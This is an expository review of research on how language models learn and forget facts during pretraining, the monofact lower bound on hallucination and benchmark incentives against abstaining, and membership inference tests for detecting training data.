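In their retraining experiment, Kandpal and colleagues deleted documents from an entire corpus. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) edited much shorter stretches of training, using the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2. OLMo 2's developers published its training text in order, along with checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training).

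Nadkarni and colleagues looked for facts that a model got wrong at every checkpoint before a particular one, then got right at that checkpoint and for some time afterwards. They went back to the preceding checkpoint, edited the next batch of documents, and repeated that stretch of training, which lasted 500 steps for the smaller model and 150 for the larger one. To test a fact such as the capital of France, they had the model rank a list of possible answers.

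One version of the experiment replaced every document that named both the subject and the object of a target fact. If the models had learned the facts only from those documents, their accuracy should have dropped to the majority baseline, the score for always choosing the most common answer to that type of question. Accuracy did drop, but it stayed 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above the baseline, depending on the model and the point in training. Another version replaced every document that named either the subject or the object, which completely suppressed learning in both models. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed in either version.

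Only one recent batch differed, so the model had still trained on earlier documents about these facts. Those documents can't fully explain why it learned them, because it still got the facts wrong after training on them. It also failed to learn the facts when all mentions were removed from the recent batch, even though the earlier documents were unchanged. Recent documents that named only one of the two entities must have helped, perhaps by letting the model connect information across documents or by making it more familiar with the names.

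It is hard to tell which of those documents mattered, because removing all mentions changed between 17.3% and 43.7% of the batch, whereas removing only co-occurrences changed at most 4.7%. Both experiments also ran within the first 3,150 steps of pretraining, when OLMo 2 was learning fastest, so a fully trained model may behave differently.

The pattern was similar for exam questions, many of which don't involve a pair of named entities. Nadkarni and colleagues used the keyword search method BM25 to find the 1,000 most relevant documents for each question, and replaced those. The smaller model's accuracy on the target questions fell from 89.8% to 48.3% on SciQ, a set of science questions. On MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, it also started at 89.8% but fell only to 76.0%. Always choosing the most common answer would have scored 25% and 27%, respectively.

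### Learning a fact in another language

A model might also learn a fact from text in one language and use it in another. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, using a 572-million-parameter model that had learned from English text and code. They continued its training on several versions of a Persian web corpus, after removing sentences related to 500 facts. They then tested each resulting model in Persian with five answer choices per question, so a random guess would be right 20% of the time.

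One set of wrong answers contained random answers to the same type of question, and the other contained plausible alternatives. For an Iranian's birthplace, for example, these were other large Iranian cities.

| Persian text used in training | Accuracy with plausible alternatives | Accuracy with random alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 31.4% |
| Full corpus | 46.6% | 61.6% |
| No sentences naming both subject and object | 40.0% | 54.2% |
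| No sentences naming the subject | 32.4% | 42.4% |
| Similar amount of unrelated text removed | 47.2% | 61.4% |

Removing the sentences that named both entities in a fact, such as a person and their birthplace, lowered accuracy by only about seven points. The model could still learn from a passage that names the person in one sentence and the birthplace in the next. Finding no sentence that names both is therefore poor evidence that a model never encountered the fact. Removing every sentence that named the subject lowered accuracy about twice as much. The model trained without unrelated text did as well as the one trained on the full corpus, so the losses came from removing relevant text rather than from having less text.

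Some knowledge did transfer from English. With every sentence naming the subject removed, the model correctly answered 39.9% of the Persian questions whose English versions it got right, and 24.4% of the others (both with plausible alternatives). For the model without any Persian training, these figures were 27.5% and 24.1%, so the difference wasn't only because some facts were easier in both languages. Transfer depended on how often the English text mentioned the subject. Accuracy stayed near that of the English-only model for subjects with fewer than 1,000 English mentions, and reached 46–51% for those with 100,000 to 10 million.

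The experiment also shows that a name can help the model guess the answer. Of the facts about Persian subjects that the model had answered correctly in English, it got 55.2% right in Persian when the wrong options were random, but only 25.0% when they were plausible. A Persian name is often enough to pick out the one Iranian city on a list, but it doesn't help much in choosing between Shiraz and Isfahan. The 25.0% figure is based on only about 24 facts, so it is imprecise.

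### Exposure that doesn't lead to recall

The opposite inference, that a model knows a fact because it has seen it, fails even more often. When Nadkarni and colleagues moved documents that named both entities in a fact into an earlier batch, the model learned more of the facts early, but not all of them.

The curve from Christoph and colleagues suggests that a single matching sentence contributes little. For their most efficient learner, it predicts that one matching sentence raises the chance of a correct answer from 12% to 19%, and that 99 raise it to 49%. These models had fewer than half a billion parameters, and larger ones would do better. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found the same upward trend across languages in OLMo, where it appeared early in training and strengthened over time.

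Training on a document once has a small direct effect. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the final 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's training with new documents inserted, each chosen by coin flip from a matched pair. They compared the result with the published model, which had trained on the same data without the insertions. Seeing a document once raised its average log-probability per token by 0.0221 more than that of its unseen partner, making each token about 2% more probable on average (e^0.0221 ≈ 1.022). For scientific papers inserted up to 32 times, the effect grew almost in proportion to the number of exposures. They measured the probability of whole documents rather than the model's ability to answer questions, but a 2% change would rarely turn a wrong answer into a right one.

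Smith and colleagues propose that rare facts are harder to recall because a model stores many facts in the same weights, where they interfere with one another. To be recalled, a fact has to stand out from that interference. In their account, repetition strengthens the fact's signal, and larger models have less interference. Their measurements fit this explanation, but they didn't look inside the models to confirm it.

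#### Forgetting

A model can also lose a fact it has learned. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) inserted passages about fictional people and things into a model's pretraining data and tracked the probability the model gave to the facts in them. *Facts in Stats* (2025) summarizes the result as knowledge building up through many small updates, which gradually fade unless the fact appears again. Banaei and colleagues saw similar fading. Documents they inserted in the first 4,000 of 23,852 updates retained at most 21% of their peak effect by the end of training.

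How quickly a model forgets a fact can depend on the text it is trained on next. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), researchers taught a model one fact and then ten others, repeating this for 24 original facts. When they taught the later facts by repeating the same statements, the model could still answer questions about the original fact only 8–9% of the time. When they used varied examples instead, it could do so 44–48% of the time. How they had taught the original fact made little difference. A count of the passages about a fact therefore doesn't account for the effect of what the model later read about other things.

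In the same experiments, a statement could remain more probable than before training even after the model stopped answering questions about it. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) reports a larger gap between prediction and recall. As a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the same documents for 100 passes, its predictions of their text improved until they levelled off, but its recall of the facts in them peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed. This is an extreme case, because developers don't normally repeat pretraining text so many times, but it shows that a model can become better at predicting a passage while becoming worse at answering questions about it.

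Timing also matters, but it would be hard to build into a label. Gottesman and colleagues found that their 1-billion-parameter model learned the most facts about countries between training steps 80,000 and 100,000, and the most about religions between steps 60,000 and 80,000.

#### Contradictory documents

A corpus can contain the right answer alongside wrong ones. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) studies this with pairs of biographies that differ in one detail, such as which university a person attends. A co-occurrence count would show that the model was exposed to both universities, but not which one it will name.

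The number of different wrong answers matters as well as how often they appear. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) considers a model that reproduces the frequencies in its training text. If half of the documents give the correct answer and the rest all give the same wrong answer, the two are equally probable. If the rest are split evenly among five wrong answers, each of those has a probability of 10%, compared with 50% for the correct answer. A developer would need to count the competing answers as well as the correct one.

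A model can also learn false statements about facts it didn't already know. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025), researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on altered facts. For facts it hadn't known, the model gave the false answer it was trained on in 55.6% of cases and a different wrong answer in 37.2%. It gave the true answer in the remaining 7.1%, and the researchers have no explanation for why it did so after training on a false one.

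### Stored facts that the model can't produce

Models store some facts that they can recall in only one direction, a problem known as the reversal curse. A model may say where Oasis played their first gig, yet fail to name the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 could recall 82.9% of the facts it had stored when the question followed the order of the original text, and 74% when the question reversed it. Both questions have the same co-occurrence count, so they would get the same exposure label.

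The reversal curse seems to be a problem with recall rather than storage. When Calderon and colleagues gave models a list of possible answers, reversed questions were no harder than the others, and nine of the 13 models did better on the reversed ones. Letting GPT-5 reason before it answered reduced the gap between the two kinds of question from nine points to two.

Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. But it could directly recall only 63.3% of the obscure facts it had stored, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. The largest recent models may therefore have trouble with rare facts largely because they fail to retrieve them. However, page views are only a rough measure of how often a model saw a fact in training, and a fact on Wikipedia isn't especially rare compared with others on the web.

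In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for knowledge that doesn't show up in a model's answers. They asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 facts, such as who wrote a book or which company made a product, and collected 1,000 answers to each question. If the correct answer never came up, they added it. Using other questions, they then trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activations to score how likely each answer was to be right.

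The measure of knowledge is similar to an AUROC, calculated over the correct and incorrect answers to each question. The classifier's score was on average 40% higher, in relative terms, than the best score from the model's output probabilities. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama, so the amount of hidden knowledge varies a lot between models.

Gekhman and colleagues found that in 9% of questions, the model never produced the correct answer in 1,000 attempts, but a classifier ranked it above every wrong answer. For example, they asked Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58. Its most probable answer was BMW, which makes an engine called the B58. The reference answer, "Volvo Buses", never appeared in the model's attempts, but the classifier ranked it first.

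The correct label for such a question depends on how people will use the model as well as on what it has learned. The model has stored something useful, but it can pick out the answer only when someone else suggests it, and a user who knew the answer wouldn't need to ask. "Abstain" is the better label if the model will answer directly, but "answer" may be better if it can reason first, because Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovers around half of the facts that models have stored but can't recall directly.

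### When absence is good evidence

Of the two inferences, "not in the corpus, so not known" is more reliable, but only for certain facts. The evidence from Oji and colleagues is strongest for questions where every Persian sentence naming the subject had been removed from the training data and the model couldn't answer in English either. When the alternative answers were plausible, the model got 24.4% of these questions right, almost the same as the 24.1% for the model that had never trained on Persian. Nadkarni and colleagues likewise found that removing every recent mention of either entity stopped a model from learning a fact, but removing only their co-occurrences did not.

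So a developer should look for any mention of the subject, in any language, rather than for passages that also name the answer. The answer must also be hard to guess. If the corpus never mentions a minor poet, the model is very unlikely to know the poet's exact date of birth, but it might still guess the poet's native language from the name. Standard tests contain few questions with both an unmentioned subject and a hard-to-guess answer. Nearly all the questions in the set built by Kusuma and colleagues have a supporting document, and the corpus may well mention the subjects of many of the others.

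A fact's presence in the training corpus indicates that a model knows it mainly when the fact appears very often. The models that Christoph and colleagues trained correctly answered 79–89% of questions about facts with at least 1,024 matching sentences, but only 26–33% of questions about less frequent facts. Developers have little need for abstention labels on the most frequent facts. A model is most likely to make something up about a fact that appears only once or twice, but a label based on exposure still marks that fact as one the model should answer.

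## Facts seen once and the lower bound on hallucination

The number of facts that appear only once in a corpus indicates how much is missing from the corpus. Kalai and Vempala (2024) used this idea in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* to prove a lower bound on hallucination. The bound applies even to a model with perfect memory and error-free training text.

### Estimating what a sample has missed

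Suppose a training text consists of ten documents, each giving one person's birthday. Four give Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, and the other three are obituaries, each of a different person who appears in no other document. How likely is an eleventh document from the same source to give a birthday that isn't in the first ten?

Alan Turing devised an estimate for problems of this kind, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. The Good-Turing estimate is the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by the number of observations. For facts in a corpus, it is called the monofact rate. Here the rate is 3/10, or 30%, even though 60% of the facts appear only once, because the divisor is the ten documents, not the five people.

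This works because one of the ten documents, removed at random, can stand in for the newcomer. Its birthday is missing from the other nine only if it is one of the three obituaries, which happens three times in ten. The method doesn't require knowing how many people there are or how often documents mention each of them. Ten documents give a very rough estimate, but by the guarantee that Kalai and Vempala use, an estimate from a million documents is within 0.7 percentage points of the truth at least 95% of the time.

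A bigger corpus doesn't necessarily have a lower monofact rate. Kalai and Vempala note that in collections with a few very common items and many rare ones, the share of items that appear once often stays constant as the collection grows. Developers also remove duplicate pages, which can turn a fact seen several times into one seen once.

### Why a calibrated model makes things up

The bound concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts. One of Kalai and Vempala's examples is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. Systematic facts, by contrast, follow from a rule. A model that has learned how numbers are ordered can tell that 572 is less than 120,523 without having seen that comparison, so there is no statistical reason for it to get such facts wrong.

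The bound also depends on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala extend this to models that generate text. A model is calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability have, on average, the same probability in real text. They group statements by meaning, so all the ways of wording one fact count together.

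A calibrated model can still generate many falsehoods. Suppose it generates each of 1,000 statements about people's lunches with probability 0.0001, so together they make up 10% of its output. If 50 of the statements are true and together make up 10% of real text, the model is perfectly calibrated on this group, even though the other 950 are false.

The calibration error measures the departure from this ideal on a scale from 0 to 1:

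calibration error = ½ Σ |p(B)/|B| − g(y)|

Here g(y) is the probability that the model generates statement y, B is the group containing y and other statements with similar probabilities, |B| is the number of statements in B, and p(B) is the share of real text that B makes up. The sum runs over all statements.

If the monofact rate is 20%, about 20% of the statements in new text will be facts that the training data lacked. A calibrated model must therefore generate unseen statements about 20% of the time. But it has no way to distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and nearly all unseen statements are false, so nearly all of that 20% will be hallucinations.

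A model that only repeated facts from its training data would never hallucinate, but its calibration error would be at least 20%, because it would assign zero probability to statements that make up 20% of real text.

### The assumptions and the size of the bound

Kalai and Vempala prove the result for a model that generates text without a prompt, under the following assumptions.

| Assumption | How reality can differ |
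|---|---|
| Documents are independent samples from one unchanging source. | The world changes, and websites copy one another. |
| Each document states at most one fact. | A biography may state dozens. |
| The training text contains no falsehoods. | Real corpora contain many errors. |
| There are at least eᵐ false statements for every true one, where m measures how rare true statements are. | A yes/no question has only one wrong answer. |
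| Given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency in real text. | Someone who eats the same lunch every day is predictable. |

Errors in the training text would probably make a model hallucinate more, so the lower bound is still useful in that case. But Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that having several facts in a document might reduce hallucination, and then the bound might not hold. They also relax the last assumption, which they call regularity, to let some unseen statements be more likely than others, but the resulting bound is weaker.

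If the assumptions hold, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − calibration error − 3e⁻ᵐ/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/N)

where N is the number of training documents. The first of the two small terms allows for the chance that an unseen statement is true, and the second for sampling error in the monofact rate.

With a million documents, a monofact rate of 0.20, a calibration error of 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the last term is √(6 ln 120/1,000,000), or about 0.005. If m is large enough to ignore the second-to-last term, the hallucination rate is at least 0.20 − 0.05 − 0.005 = 0.145, which means that at least 14.5% of the statements the model generates are false.

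The bound depends heavily on m. With a million false statements for every true one, 3e⁻ᵐ/δ is only 0.00006. But a birthday has only 364 wrong dates for each right one, which raises the term to 0.165 and makes the bound uninformative in this example. The original theorem is therefore much better suited to lunches and made-up citations than to birthdays.

The same reasoning applies separately to each type of fact. Kalai and Vempala suggest that perhaps half of all posts about who ate what, where and when describe something that no other post mentions, in which case a calibrated model would make up about half of its statements of this kind. References to published articles should have a low monofact rate, since authors, universities and indexes all list them. Yet models have often made up references, which the theorem doesn't explain. Kalai and Vempala suggest that the models may lack the capacity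 to store so many titles.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, derive a related bound that doesn't require calibration. They start from the innovation rate, which is how often a model generates statements that weren't in its training data. With probability at least 1 − δ,

hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(δ|U|))

where K limits the number of true facts and |U| is the number of unseen statements. With 1,000 true facts, a million unseen statements and δ = 0.05, at least 98% of the model's new statements are false. Calibration matters in Kalai and Vempala's theorem because it forces a model to make new statements in the first place.

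### From generating statements to answering questions

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory to cover models that answer questions and training text that contains some "I don't know" replies. A revised version appeared in *Nature* in 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

They start from an easier task, which is judging whether a given statement is valid. Imagine a test in which half of the statements come from real, error-free text and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test if we count a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

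error rate when generating ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − |V|/|E| − calibration gap

where |V| is the number of valid statements. The calibration gap is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to statements above the cut-off and the share of real text that those statements make up.

The factor of two arises because errors make up only half of the test, so each one has a 1/(2|E|) chance of appearing. If the model wrongly accepts an error, it must generate that error with a probability above the cut-off of 1/|E|, which is more than twice as high. The model may also wrongly reject valid statements by giving them too little probability. If it is calibrated, it still generates statements from below the cut-off about as often as real text contains them. Too few of those statements are valid to take up much of that probability, so the rest goes to errors.

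For a birthday that is absent from the training data, the model can do no better than chance on the test. Its error rate there is one half, so it will nearly always be wrong when it names a date. Adding this up over all the absent birthdays gives a bound based on the singleton rate, which is the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples. With at least 99% probability,

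error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − calibration gap

where W is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. For birthdays, 2/W is only 0.005, so this version works where the original fails. But it needs more data. With a singleton rate of 0.20 and a calibration gap of 0.05, the bound is about 0.14 for a billion training examples and only 0.03 for a million.

Examples of "I don't know" in the pretraining corpus don't eliminate hallucination. If 70% of the birthday questions in the corpus are followed by a date and the other 30% by "I don't know", a calibrated model asked about someone it has never encountered will decline about 30% of the time and otherwise guess a date.

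The theory is consistent with the fact that models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, since the corpus mentions every capital many times and the singleton rate is therefore near zero. Other errors have different causes. A model may miscount the letters in a word because it processes text in multi-letter tokens, even if the word appears often in the corpus.

### Testing the bound by changing the monofact rate

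Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory by controlling how often each fact appeared. They began with bigram models, which generate each item in a sequence based only on the item before it. Each training example was a film record listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. A generated record counted as a hallucination if it didn't match a real one.

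As the monofact rate rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0 to 50%. If the model were perfectly calibrated and the theory's other assumptions held, a monofact rate of 100% would make nearly every generated record false. But calibration error rose with the monofact rate, which lowers the lower bound on hallucination. Miao and Kearns treat the theorem as a guide to the direction of the effect, because the exact relationship varied with the model and the data.

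The researchers then made some models less calibrated on purpose. In a training set of 5,000 records, they counted 312 (about 6%) an extra time, which halved the hallucination rate in some cases. The effect was largest when the monofact rate was high. Repeating every record had no effect because it left the relative frequencies unchanged.

The researchers also fine-tuned four small language models on invented biographies. For T5-small, repeating 5% of the examples ten times each near the end of training reduced hallucination by roughly 40%. The same treatment made the two GPT-2 models hallucinate more. They improved only when the repetition came at the start of training, and by just 8–10%. GPT-2 is closer in design to today's chatbots than T5 is, so 8–10% is probably the better guide to how much repetition could reduce their hallucination.

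These hallucination rates come from biographies that the models generated freely. When Miao and Kearns asked T5-small to complete specific facts, such as a named person's birthday, its error rate stayed about the same after the repetition. Repetition seems to have made the model more likely to produce statements it had already learned well, which helps less when a user chooses the question.

### Unseen statements that turn out to be true

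Under the regularity assumption, a model has almost no chance of generating a true statement that it hasn't seen. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, point out that this rules out scientific discovery. But chemistry, for instance, makes some unseen materials far more plausible than others.

They therefore divide unseen statements into a large arbitrary group and a smaller "frontier" of plausible candidates. If each candidate the model proposes has a probability γ of being true, the model makes γ/(1 − γ) discoveries for every hallucination on the frontier. At γ = 50%, it makes one discovery per hallucination, and at γ = 10%, it makes one discovery for every nine hallucinations. A higher monofact rate should increase both discoveries and hallucinations, because a calibrated model then generates more unseen statements.

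To test this, Uzunoglu and colleagues trained two open models, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 3 12B, to propose the chemical formula of a material with given properties. The training materials came from a November 2024 copy of a public database, and the test materials first appeared in a later copy. They counted a chemical system (a set of elements, such as iron and oxygen) as a monofact if it appeared in only one training example.

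The number of discoveries rose with the monofact rate for both models. With 16 attempts per material, gpt-oss-20b found 21.3% of the test formulas when no chemical system was a monofact and 27.8% when all of them were. The models also made more discoveries at higher monofact rates in a second task, where they had to find a change to a DNA sequence that would produce a given pattern of gene activity.

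A training set with many monofacts usually covers more chemical systems, which alone could explain the result. To check this, the researchers kept every training set at 10,000 examples from 5,000 systems and changed only how the examples were divided among the systems. Discoveries still increased with the monofact rate. The link disappeared when they trained the model for three or five passes over the same data. The repeated passes raised its calibration error most where monofacts were common.

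On unseen materials from the same database copy as the training data, gpt-oss-20b produced more discoveries and more hallucinations as the monofact rate rose. An output counted as a discovery only if it matched the recorded formula exactly, so some of the apparent hallucinations may have been valid materials.

The rule "absent from the corpus, so abstain" works best for facts that are hard to guess, because it relies on much the same idea as regularity.

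### A rate for many facts, not a verdict on one

The theorem uses the facts that appear once only to estimate how much is missing from the training data. It doesn't imply that a model should abstain on those facts. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* shows this by constructing a calibrated model that almost exactly reaches the lower bound. Whenever this model answers a question that it saw in training, even only once, it answers correctly. All its errors are on questions whose answers it never saw.

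Two models trained on the ten birthday documents have the same monofact rate, 30%, but may need different abstention policies. One might remember all five birthdays, while the other remembers Einstein's and Curie's but has failed to learn the three from the obituaries. If the first model abstained on the obituary birthdays, it would lose three correct answers and prevent no hallucinations. For the second model, abstaining on them would be the right policy. Choosing the right policy for each model would require testing what it recalls, because the monofact rate is the same for both.

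Real models are often more like the second one, since they seldom learn a fact from a single exposure. Their hallucination rate can therefore be well above the bound, which includes only the errors that even perfect memory can't prevent. The monofact rate also depends on the mix of questions in the training data, so if users ask about obscure people more often than the corpus mentions them, a model will be asked about unseen facts more often than that rate suggests.

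A developer could still compare monofact rates across types of fact, and collect more abstention examples for obituary dates than for capital cities. Even this comparison requires accurate counts of facts that appear exactly once.

### Why a model that abstains can escape the bound

Kalai and colleagues argue, contrary to some writers, that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, meaning models with no training beyond pretraining. They describe a simple counterexample, a program that has a calculator and a database of answers and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates. This is consistent with the theorem because the program is badly calibrated to ordinary text, where people seldom decline to finish a sentence.

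Base models tend to be calibrated because pretraining minimizes a loss, a number that falls as the model gives more probability to the real text. The calibration gap equals the rate at which this loss would change if the model scaled all its higher probabilities up or down together. If the gap isn't zero, scaling them in one direction would lower the loss, and training tends to make that change.

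Later training has other objectives and can break this link. In OpenAI's tests on multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that its replies score higher. Abstention fine-tuning deliberately moves a model away from the base model's calibration. If the singleton rate is 20%, a model that never hallucinates must have a calibration gap of nearly 20%, which can come from declining questions whose answers were in the training text.

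Developers have had little incentive to make their models abstain. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", which rewards guessing, while the tenth gave partial credit. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answered slightly more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini, but more than three quarters of its answers were wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors by abstaining.

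Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, so that a model can take the penalty for a mistake into account. They tested this on SimpleQA with four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They also tested a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges that the answers disagree. The table shows GPT-5's average score per question, with one point for a correct answer and none for abstaining.

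| Scoring rule | GPT-5 alone | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty for errors, rule not stated | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Errors cost one point, rule not stated | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Errors cost one point, rule stated | 0.18 | 0.30 |

The safeguard lowered accuracy, as usually measured, for all four models, including GPT-5, but it raised their scores when errors carried a penalty. Stating the penalty rule helped GPT-5 even without the safeguard. However, when the stated penalty was three or nine points per error, none of the models was cautious enough without the safeguard. All four scored below zero and would have done better by declining every question.

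## Membership inference: testing whether a text was in the training data

Membership inference needs only a model's outputs, so outsiders can use it to test whether a text was in a training corpus they can't search. Texts in the training data are called members, and all others are non-members. Researchers usually call these tests attacks because they study them mainly as a threat to the privacy of people who appear in the data.

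### Scoring how predictable a text is

Pretraining raises the probability of the training text, so texts in the training data (members) should be more predictable to the model than other texts (non-members). The simplest test calculates a text's loss, the negative average log-probability of its tokens, and classifies the text as a member if the loss is below a chosen threshold. Wu and Cao (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models*, point out that this can produce many false alarms, because a good model also predicts many unseen texts well. For example, a new web page that reproduces a standard software licence has a low loss.

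Several tests try to correct for this. One divides the loss by the text's zlib-compressed size, because repetitive text is easy both to compress and to predict. Another, Min-K%, averages the log-probabilities of only the least likely tokens, often the bottom 20%. In a ten-token sentence about an obscure poet, those might be the poet's surname and a date, which a model would be unlikely to predict without having seen them. Min-K%++ also compares each token with its alternatives by replacing its log-probability, ln p, with (ln p − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability across all possible next tokens.

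*Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (Ke, Liu and colleagues, 2026) subtracts half the entropy of the model's prediction from the loss at each token. Suppose a model gives the actual next token a probability of 0.5, so the loss is 0.7. If only one other token is possible, the entropy is also 0.7, and the adjusted loss is 0.35. If 100 other tokens share the remaining probability equally, the entropy is 3.0, and the adjusted loss is −0.8. The second case is better evidence of membership because the model gave the actual token half the probability when there were 101 possible tokens instead of two.

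All these scores require token probabilities, which many commercial models don't reveal. Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025) use only generated text in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*. They give the model the first half of a text and have it write the rest, usually 50 times. For each attempt, they measure coverage, the share of the real second half that the model reproduced in word sequences of at least a set length. If the second half has 40 words and the model reproduces ten of them in a row, the coverage is 25%. The text's score is the highest coverage from any attempt. More attempts give better results, but 50 attempts use about 50 times as many tokens as the text contains.

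In *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, Niu, Ge and Huang (2026) estimate how likely the model is to produce each word of a text. They sample the model's next word many times and count how often it matches the real one, with partial credit for words of similar meaning. They then repeat this with non-members placed before the text being tested, and again with members, because these added texts change the predictability of members and non-members by different amounts. With ten samples per word, a 32-word text takes 32 × 10 × 3 = 960 queries.

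### Comparing the model with reference models

A text's loss depends on how difficult the text is as well as on whether the model has seen it. The Likelihood Ratio Attack, or LiRA, separates the two by training many reference models that resemble the target model. About half of them train on the text and the rest don't. LiRA fits one normal distribution to the losses of the first group and another to the losses of the second, then calculates

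Λ = p_in(target's loss) / p_out(target's loss)

where p_in and p_out are the heights of the two curves at the loss of the model under test. A ratio above 1 is evidence of membership. Multiplying it by the odds of membership before the test gives the odds after it.

Suppose the reference models have an average loss of 2.98 if they trained on the text and 3.00 if they didn't. This gap is about the size of the effect that Banaei and colleagues measured for a single exposure. If the standard deviation in both groups is 0.05 and the target's loss is 2.94, then

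Λ = e^(−0.04²/(2 × 0.05²)) / e^(−0.06²/(2 × 0.05²)) = e^0.4 ≈ 1.5

A text that had a 50% chance of being in the training data now has a 60% chance. The evidence is weak because the two curves overlap almost completely. If every text behaved like this one, the test's AUROC would be 0.61.

### Why early results looked so good

To evaluate a membership inference test, researchers need texts that they know were or weren't in the model's training data. When the training data was secret, they often sorted texts by date. The widely used benchmark WikiMIA treats Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from 2023 onwards as non-members. A model released between those dates has probably trained on the first group and can't have trained on the second.

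But the two groups also differ in their subjects and vocabulary. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment with a "blind" classifier, which uses only the words in each text, without access to the language model. On WikiMIA, it identified 94.7% of the members while wrongly flagging 5% of the non-members, far better than any membership test proposed for the benchmark. A test can therefore score well on WikiMIA by detecting an article's age, even if the model retains no trace of the article.

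Hallinan and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing old and new versions of the same Wikipedia articles. For GPT-4, n-gram coverage had an AUROC of 0.84 on an ordinary date split but only 0.57 on the matched articles. The 0.57 may be a little too low, because the newer versions could retain sentences the model saw in the older ones. Even so, most of the apparent success on the date split seems to have come from differences in date and topic.

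Splitting texts at random doesn't always solve the problem. The MIMIR benchmark takes members from the training portion of the Pile and non-members from its test portion, excluding test texts that overlap heavily with the training portion. Wang and colleagues explain that this exclusion can introduce another difference between members and non-members. If two copies of a rare document land in the training portion, the usual deduplication leaves one, but if both land in the test portion, both remain, because the benchmark compares test texts only with training texts. On some MIMIR splits, a blind classifier reached an AUROC of up to 0.86.

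In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such differences by deliberately mismatching members and non-members. The mismatch shifted AUROC by up to 0.42. They tried 15 tests that don't learn from labelled examples, and none was robust to it.

The same caution applies to the newest detectors. Niu and colleagues' method averaged AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.85 on WikiMIA, depending on text length. On a later benchmark in the same series, with 120 members and 120 non-members, it identified an average of 42% of members at a 5% false positive rate across GPT-5-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku. These results would be much more convincing if a blind classifier failed on the same texts.

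Ke and colleagues tested their method on both kinds of benchmark. Its average AUROC was 0.70 on WikiMIA and 0.60 on MIMIR, where code raised the average. For the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, it scored 0.87 on GitHub code, but only 0.55 on general web pages, 0.56 on biomedical papers and 0.59 on Wikipedia. Those three sources are closer to the text from which a model learns facts.

### Results on matched texts

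Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by using the order of Pythia's training text. They took checkpoints from step 97,000, shortly before the end of the first pass through the Pile, and used texts from before that step as members and texts from after it as non-members. Pythia's developers had removed duplicates and shuffled the text, so the two groups should differ only by chance. Consistent with this, blind classifiers performed at about chance, with AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.51.

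Shi and colleagues used OLMo 2 and matched each group of members to the non-members in vocabulary and, where possible, in date and quality. Blind classifiers averaged 0.50 on these texts too. The researchers tried 18 tests, including three trained on known members and non-members.

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models, each on a random half of a pool of web documents from C4. This allowed LiRA to compare models trained on a document with models trained without it. Each attack used 128 reference models.

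| Source | Models tested | Test | AUROC on pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Pythia, 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters | Six tests, including loss and Min-K% | 0.49–0.51 |
| Hallinan and colleagues | Pythia, 1.4 to 12 billion | N-gram coverage | 0.53–0.54 |
| Shi and colleagues | OLMo 2, 1 to 32 billion | Loss adjusted with zlib | 0.57–0.61 |
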